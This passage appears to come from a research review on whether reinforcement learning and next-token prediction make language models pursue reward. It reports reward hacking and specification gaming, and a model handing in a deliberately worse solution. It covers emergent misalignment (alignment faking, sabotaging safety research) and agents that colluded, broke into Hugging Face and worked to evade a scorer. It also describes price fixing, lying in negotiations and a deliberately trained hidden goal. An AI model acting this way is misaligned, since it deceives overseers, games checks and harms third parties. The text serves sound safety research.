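When all eight answers fail, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As with filtered imitation, the model therefore learns mostly from things it already does fairly often, which raises the question of whether this kind of RL can teach it anything new.

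### Sharpening or new ability

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

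| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. This pattern held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with base models of up to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

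Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. Guessing is nearly impossible in coding problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests. In a check of only two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was about as likely to produce the trained model's answers as its own more typical answers.

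Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight helped slightly. Training on a stronger model's written solutions raised the whole curve, so the limit came from learning from the model's own attempts, not from the size of the network. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a reply from June 2026, changes the procedure. It uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL to consolidate what the model learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The result shows that a training program that includes RL can extend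 the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't show that RL alone did so, because the teacher supplied the new patterns, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can extend a model's range.

The narrower claim has held up better than the broad one. Standard RL on short problems, in the amounts academic groups can afford, mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on the strongest systems because their developers rarely release the base models.

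The distinction also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will finish 37% of the time. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, but the model now often completes a task that the base model almost never finished.

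### Why it matters which one is right

A sharpened model resembles a conditioned one because its training reweights behaviors the pretrained network could already produce, much as Decision Transformer reweights its records. The pretrained network's behaviors came mostly from people. Testers could therefore learn a good deal about a sharpened model by sampling the base model a few hundred times and looking for anything alarming.

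Training that finds new behavior gives no such preview. The reward then determines what the model does where the human data offers no guide, so errors in the reward matter more. A model trained this way is much closer to the open-ended maximizer that Turner and colleagues' theorem describes.

Sharpening isn't harmless either. Human text includes plenty of cheating, and if cheating passes the checker, repeated updates can make it common.

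### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The simplest example in programming is code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes eight settings, some unrelated to coding, in which a model could exploit the wording or scoring of its task. Every frontier model tested did so, and xAI's Grok 4 did it most.

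This evidence shows what the models did but not why. A model may have learned a habit that passed tests in training, it may be following "make the tests pass" literally, or it may be representing its grader and adjusting its behavior to its estimate of what the grader rewards. All three produce the same cheating code. Højmark and colleagues reserve the term reward-seeking for the third.

Some models write about graders unprompted. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. But models' written reasoning often doesn't match what they do next, and they can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed and observed how they behaved.

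They took checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on made-up documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

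| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

If the model had a fixed habit of finishing tasks, the figures in both columns would be similar. The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when the company's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. The grader's influence also tended to grow during RL across 14 coding tests that used trivial preferences, such as double quotation marks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicting preferences between users and developers, with no grader involved.

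This is the best available evidence that RL can make a language model pursue reward, but it has limits. The checkpoints were not released products, and the trend varied between tests. The documents also made honesty more salient in general, which probably explains why both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before the fine-tuning. The method also cannot distinguish a model that cares about approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, since both follow the grader when observed. A milder possibility is that the model treats the grader as the best authority on what the task requires. The documents about the leadership's wishes are evidence against this but don't rule it out.

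Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, sided with the user.

### When hacking spreads to other behavior

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards could make a model misbehave in other ways too. Its researchers gave a model information about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through made-up documents, and then trained it by RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and on unrelated tests it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged safety research.

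In other experiments, reward hacking spread to broader misalignment less consistently. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to use the hacks when the prompt described them, even though it also told them not to. In one test, a model could get a firm to expand its role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. A 7-billion-parameter model did this 65% of the time in one run. Other models barely changed, and in one setup GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, became better behaved. OpenAI's earlier *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reported mixed results. A version of o3-mini that hacked rewards sabotaged oversight more often, while a GPT-4o model trained on examples of hacking showed no misalignment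 on the main measure.

An experiment from Anthropic's study counts against the idea that misbehavior spreads because the model becomes a reward maximizer, pursuing reward and dropping every other constraint. Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated it at Redwood Research and report the results in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would fail. The models ended up hacking nearly every time and scored much worse on tests of misbehavior. When the researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable here, the models still hacked, but their misbehavior scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

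Both groups got their reward in the same way, so one sentence should have made little difference if the training had taught a general pursuit of reward. The better explanation, as Andreas's account of language models would suggest, is that training a model to cheat against instructions makes it more like a character who cheats, while training it to cheat with permission does not. In the OpenAI study, hacking also increased the activity of an internal feature linked to toxic characters, even in the GPT-4o model that gave no misaligned answers.

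That explanation is incomplete. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then produced favorable statements about hacking and arguments for that view in debate. After RL, it misbehaved more than models trained without such documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about cheating evidently don't determine what it learns from cheating. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving permission in the prompt.

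Learning to hack may teach a model both lessons at once. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of GPT-OSS-120B that others had trained to hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

### The OpenAI agents and their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it.

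Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of tasks were like this. Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut to the expected answers. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. Over the following days, much of the agents' effort, including the break-in, went into learning how this imagined check worked and how to get past it.

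Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants who joined at the peak of the attack. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

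The agents' behavior followed their beliefs about grading, even where those beliefs were false. This fits reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it, but it fits other explanations nearly as well. An agent trying only to complete its assignment would also study the scorer if it believed the scorer determined what counted as complete. The impossible tasks also left persistent agents with little to do except cheat, as LessWrong commenters argued in the thread *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One of them noted that the test's published code does penalize answers found by an unintended route, so the agents' mistake was a reasonable inference.

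Some of the agents' behavior does not fit a selfish maximizer well. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ended their runs early to gather information for the others. Most of those that ended early had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents that used others' work without contributing. An OpenAI researcher told them that training had in some cases included collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they cooperated.

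The agents understood the rules. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. A few declined particular steps on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part, but none tried to alert a person. Their deception mostly targeted automated checks, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that they tried to fool people.

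The investigation did not cover how training produced these tendencies. Before it began, METR had urged AI companies to find out what motives drive the most serious incidents and how training produces those motives, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The obvious experiment would be to change what the agents believe about the scorer and see whether they still attack. The investigators could not run it on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated that model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

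## Evidence of planning and goals inside the network

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents did and wrote. Researchers who have a network's weights can also look for plans in its internal computation. Even a network trained only to predict might contain plans, because planning helps it predict the behavior of agents that plan. A researcher commenting on the LessWrong thread *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gave an example. If someone asks what to call a person who studies the stars, the answer is "An astronomer". To predict "An" instead of "A", the model has to work out the noun first.

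### A test for learned planning

As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a later action from these activations. A successful probe is not enough to show that the network plans, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence takes no planning.

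In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) therefore also require that changing the activations changes the behavior to match, as in the test for the robot in the ring. Search is a stronger claim, because the network would also have to compare several plans and choose the best.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the search and studied the network that proposes moves. Without search, the network is rated above 2600 on Lichess. It was trained purely by supervised learning to predict a planner's output, in this case the results of searches run with an earlier network.

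The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, which consists of the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move (the "third move"). The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. In each puzzle, the researchers replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position.

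Doing this on the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive remaining square showed an average reduction of only 0.55. The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting just one of about 1.5 million attention weights there to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

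Leela's network therefore passes the test, at least on difficult puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not examine whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that it does and that it processes information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions.

The network sometimes computes the right move in a middle layer but outputs a wrong one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would output if it stopped at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted the output toward safer play, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. Steering the activations away from safer play recovered the right move in 71.7%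 of the puzzles.

The same network estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, its estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Choosing moves to maximize this estimate, even one move ahead, would have avoided most of the mistakes. Leela's network looks ahead, but its choices also reflect rules of thumb that usually work.

### Plans for pushing boxes

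The most detailed evidence comes from networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. These networks had no built-in model of the game and no search program. Gato also learned Sokoban, but it was trained by prediction, so this evidence is less relevant to models like it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. When these predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

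To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way to walk to the boxes. They changed the activations to mark the short way as one the agent would never take, and added the first step of the long way. With this change in the last layer, the agent took the long way and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they made it push a box along the longer route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% after random changes.

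Plans also improved when the agent had more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for five steps, the routes it planned internally matched its later moves more closely. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent often walked in circles early in a level, which gave it more time to compute before making a push it couldn't undo.

The two teams disagree about whether the network performs search. Bush and colleagues saw it drop routes that wouldn't work and took this as a sign that it evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate and compare complete plans. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains the mechanism. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from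 the targets, and places negative values at obstacles. This process could find a workable route without comparing complete plans.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for plans in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write a second line, which ended in "rabbit". They used an auxiliary network to split the model's activations into features, most of which respond to a recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

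Suppressing the "rabbit" feature also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pretraining, so the result does not show what training on prediction alone can produce.

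Smaller open models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words before it. They tested further-trained Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an accountant" next, the model must choose the noun before the article. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the noun made "an" less likely.

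Rhyming was harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its rhyme features with those for another sound, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words it wrote before the rhyme didn't set up the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The model had information about the rhyme in advance but made little use of it to build the line.

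Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can be misleading evidence of planning. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem that called for a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied on the rhyming word in the first line throughout. The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is clear. Size alone can't explain it, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

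Ordinary pretraining may do little to encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen note that the training text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted. A model that fails to predict "an" still receives it and can then predict "accountant", so it gets only one word wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which could favor planning more strongly. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

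### Inside a small Decision Transformer

Researchers have found less evidence of planning and goals in networks trained on recorded behavior. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph trained a one-layer Decision Transformer on recordings of a PPO agent crossing a grid with moving obstacles. The reward was up to 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The model headed for the goal when given a target return of 0.9, avoided both the goal and the obstacles at 0, and avoided the goal but not the obstacles at −1.

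Disabling one attention head made the model enter the goal from above when the requested return was −1. Disabling the other made it hit obstacles when the requested return was 0.9. The model mostly followed simple rules that combined the requested return with what was directly in front of the agent. Joseph found no plan, but a single layer that sees only the current step was unlikely to have one. He calls the work a proof of concept.

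Chen and colleagues trained a version of Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions in the Key-to-Door task. Its predicted return changed as the run went on, and its attention focused on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. The network evidently tracked how well the run was going. But without an experiment that alters the predicted return, this is not evidence that the prediction guided the network's actions.

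### What a capable agent must know

Planning requires a way to predict what actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model that makes such predictions, however it was trained. The paper mentions Gato and RT-2 among the systems that seemed to make progress without one.

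The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for the result of each action. The agent sees the whole state, acts without randomness and takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with

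$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5, $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value.

The proof extracts the estimate by giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with some unknown probability and closes again after each push. The robot succeeds if it first turns left and the door then opens on at most $k$ of 100 pushes, or if it first turns right and the door opens on more than $k$. A competent robot chooses the turn that is more likely to succeed. If it turns right for values of $k$ below 70 and left for values above, the door must open about 70% of the time.

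Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach in a single step without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities. But their method still worked when an agent broke the assumptions. In a random world of 20 states, it produced accurate estimates from agents that failed some goals completely but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of the state, and showed that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough.

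Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. The theorem would hold even for an enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal. Nor does it show what the agent would pursue by itself, since every goal comes from outside.

### Given goals and lasting goals

A network can plan toward a goal in its current input without having any goal that lasts from one input to the next. The networks above get their goals from different sources.

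| Network | Training | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's move network | Prediction of search results | Fixed by training |
| Sokoban networks | Reinforcement learning | Fixed by training |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Text prediction, then further training | First line of the poem |
| Small Decision Transformer | Prediction of an RL agent's actions | Requested return |

Only Leela's network and the Decision Transformer learned by prediction alone. Leela's network and the Sokoban networks have lasting goals in a narrow sense, because each always plays the same game to win. But the experiments found plans for reaching the goal without isolating a representation of the goal itself. The rhyming experiments are evidence only of planning toward a goal set by the context.

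Tests of language model agents also mostly concern goals they have been given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a given goal, so a lack of skill doesn't count against it. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that coped well when the task changed form without getting harder, but could be distracted by irrelevant cues that resembled goals.

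Agents can also drift from the goals they are given. *Technical Report* (2025) tracked agents over more than 100,000 tokens of context. All of them tended to drift more from their instructions when long tasks required them to adapt and they faced pressure to do something else, partly because they became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in the context.

Newer models resist such pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximize a hedge fund's profits in a trading simulation mostly kept to that goal. But when their context began with the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued the drift. This behavior fits a predictor that infers its goal from the text so far better than an agent with a firm goal of its own, which should have returned to that goal.

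The clearest case of a lasting goal is one that researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained into a language model. They trained the model on invented documents about the flaws of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to conceal this. The model also began to exploit flaws from the documents that it had never practiced exploiting. A feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever their subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. To exploit one of the supposed flaws, the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem. Suppressing the feature and related ones cut the chance of this from about 48% to 12%.

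This shows that training can build an aim into a model's weights that affects its behavior across unrelated requests. It does not show that prediction alone would do so, because the researchers designed both the documents and the later training to produce that aim. Even in this model, some of the behavior was partly habit. The model had learned to recommend chocolate in recipes, another supposed flaw, mainly through cooking features unrelated to reward models.

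## Did next-token prediction weaken the reward-maximizer picture?

The experiments on planning found networks that work toward a goal, but in most cases the goal came from the input or from the one game the network had learned. People who accept this evidence still disagree about the reward-maximizer picture. Some think next-token prediction weakened it, some think it was never sound, and others think the optimization is still there but harder to see. Most of these arguments date from 2022, before developers trained language models as heavily with reinforcement learning as they do now, so later results can test them.

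### One predictor, many characters

The best-known argument that next-token prediction weakened the reward-maximizer picture came from janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. In September 2022, janus proposed calling a model like GPT-3 a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A simulator relates to its simulacra much as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. The same laws govern a hunting animal and a falling rock, but they don't share the animal's goal. Similarly, GPT-3 can write competent plans for two enemies in a story, then write the scene in which one plan fails.

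In pretraining, the next token always comes from the recorded text, whatever the network predicted, so training never rewards an output for making later predictions easier. A network whose goal was to predict text well, by contrast, might write text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself and resist being shut down. The goals in the text belong to its writers and characters, and they conflict with one another. janus concluded that a predictor can imitate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own, and Yudkowsky's argument about prediction suggests that its skill could exceed the writers'. A lower loss therefore need not mean a more determined agent.

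janus did not conclude that such models are safe. A character that plans well can do harm whether or not the network shares its aims, and the account applies only to a network that has learned to predict and nothing more.

The premise about outputs also becomes less accurate once many people use a model. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* points out that a chatbot's text can end up in the training data of its successors. If one version produces a very good explanation of a formula, people may repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next training run will reinforce the computation that produced it. The loss still measures only prediction, but training now favors some outputs because of their effects on the world. This loop completes only once per training run, whereas a single RL update can score more than a thousand answers.

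### Post-training as the choice of a character

Companies train chatbots much further after pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the simulator idea to this stage, crediting janus and Andreas among others. They compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant, making the model more like the kind of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

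This explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for also began to express a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Researchers also trained a model on descriptions of an assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

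Marks and colleagues also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by writing that its goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but paperclip-making is the standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

The theory is harder to refute than these examples suggest. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. People rarely behave like this, and Marks and colleagues attribute it to a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but the same explanation could fit almost any strange behavior. Much of their evidence also comes from fine-tuning on narrow sets of examples, which is a weak guide to the effects of long RL training.

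They are unsure how complete the theory is. On one view, the network only runs the Assistant, as a simulation engine runs a simulated person. On another, it has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, leaves open whether post-training adds goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether longer post-training will make models less like characters.

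If the persona account is right, a capable model need not have the drives of a reward maximizer, but it may have those of an ambitious or obedient character. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize a business's profits, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, first author on the 2019 power-seeking theorem, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that even reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that care about reward. In policy gradient methods, the reward only scales the update to the network's weights, and that update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it.

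Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's computation mostly concerns trash, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash and picking it up. A more capable version might later realize that it could press the button itself. Turner argues that it would have little reason to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and then less trash would reach the can.

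Training keeps the policies that score well, but Turner argues that this favors policies that aim at anything that went along with reward just as strongly as policies that aim at reward itself. For example, if an agent earned reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal was the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects would do as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people pursue other things.

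Turner defines a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

None of this depends on sequence modeling. The policy gradient has the same form for a transformer as for a small network that learns to control a robot from scratch, and Turner mostly had agents like the small network in mind. If the argument is right, the reward-maximizer picture was wrong about agents that PPO trained from random weights even before Decision Transformer appeared.

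Pretraining weakens one step of Turner's argument against the reward-maximizer picture. Turner had assumed that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen, but a language model has read about rewards, graders and AIs that chase high scores before its RL training begins. Turner has since withdrawn that step and now thinks reward optimization is more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still does not expect ordinary RL to produce it.

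In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the argument to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, that learn without an explicit model of the environment. Turner accepts that AIXI, which searches for the actions with the highest expected reward, would maximize reward. The argument is therefore little reassurance about programs that choose outputs by score at run time.

### When a network learns to track reward

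Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disputes even the restricted claim. A reply in the LessWrong thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a choice between two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple, input-free network to pull the left lever, and someone then swaps the levers. The network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its weights because, as Turner says, it has only a habit.

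A network with memory can be given its past choices and rewards and trained through many swaps. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches to the other one, although its weights stay fixed. Training has taught it to estimate from the rewards which lever pays.

An example with invented numbers shows when the network should switch levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, so a failure is four times as likely after a swap. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 500, four failures in a row raise them to 256 to 500, which is still below even. A fifth raises them to 1,024 to 500, and the network should switch.

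The example shows that an algorithm with no model of the environment can train a network that has one and uses it to get reward. It doesn't show that the network would pass Turner's test, because pulling the right lever and getting the reward are the same thing here. Separating the two would require a task that the agent could complete without getting the reward.

Gwern goes further and sees little difference between PPO and next-token prediction as sources of agency. In this view, a large enough network trained on enough records of agents will become agentic under either loss, and will lose that agency if the data or the network is cut far enough. Gwern also calls imitation a form of offline reinforcement learning, which is too loose if it means that the two learn the same policy. In the ring, a clone of the random walkers still wanders, while offline RL on the same records finds the shortest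 route. But a clone of demonstrators who were pursuing a goal will reproduce much of that pursuit.

### Why tools might become agents

In 2022, Gwern read Decision Transformer and Gato as signs that prediction would lead to powerful agents. Gwern argued that a Decision Transformer is a model of its environment, so a user can search it for better plans or ask it for a higher score. This description fits the Trajectory Transformer better than Gato, which doesn't predict observations or take a desired return. Gwern noticed that Gato's training data had been filtered by score and was unsure whether Gato counted as a Decision Transformer. Gwern's stronger argument was that such a small, simple model already worked as well as it did, and that a larger one would probably do better.

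Gwern's older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains why developers would turn a capable predictor into an agent. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal to build AI as a tool, which works out the best action and shows it to a person, rather than as an agent, which carries the action out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

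Gwern argues that agents have an economic advantage over tools because they don't have to wait for a person's approval. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast tool can only double the speed of the whole process. Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which outside software to use. An agent can also choose to only answer, so one that has learned when to act should do at least as well as a tool.

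*Tools want to become agents* reaches a related conclusion with a shorter argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan within the available resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, so the best plan is likely to use it.

Developers have since done roughly what Gwern expected. WebGPT browsed the web in 2021, and CUA-Master, which trained on its own attempts, now operates whole computers. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their engineers intended it.

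A commenter on LessWrong objected that language models had turned out to be far less agentic than they were intelligent, and that nobody who made these older arguments had predicted this. Gwern answered that the models wrote plans without being asked and that people had connected them to tools within weeks. Both can be true. Competition explains why people turn predictors into agents, but an agent that follows instructions does not necessarily care about reward.

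### Danger without a lasting goal

The pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that an AI system can be dangerous without being an agent. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) imagines a GPT-like model with excellent judgment, no memory between calls and no wishes of its own. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

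The user in the story has read about AI safety and doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened otherwise. One call to the model adds a clock because the others are poorly coordinated. Another stores all the calls' results in a database and shuts down duplicate programs. Together they become an agent that pursues paperclips, although the underlying model has not changed and never had the goal of building an agent.

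In Veedrac's account, the model proposes an agent because an agent is an effective way to get paperclips. Forbidding the model to call itself would not help, because the next best answer calls a different model. If the user asks only for advice on running a factory, the best advice may be to build a technology too dangerous for anyone to have. The more strongly a process has optimized the answers, the more likely they are to include proposals like these.

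One reader of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objected on the Alignment Forum that agency and optimization power are not independent under any reasonable definitions. Veedrac, who wrote the post, concedes part of this, since the model had to consider what its program would do. The model reasons about consequences within a single answer but has no goal that lasts from one answer to the next.

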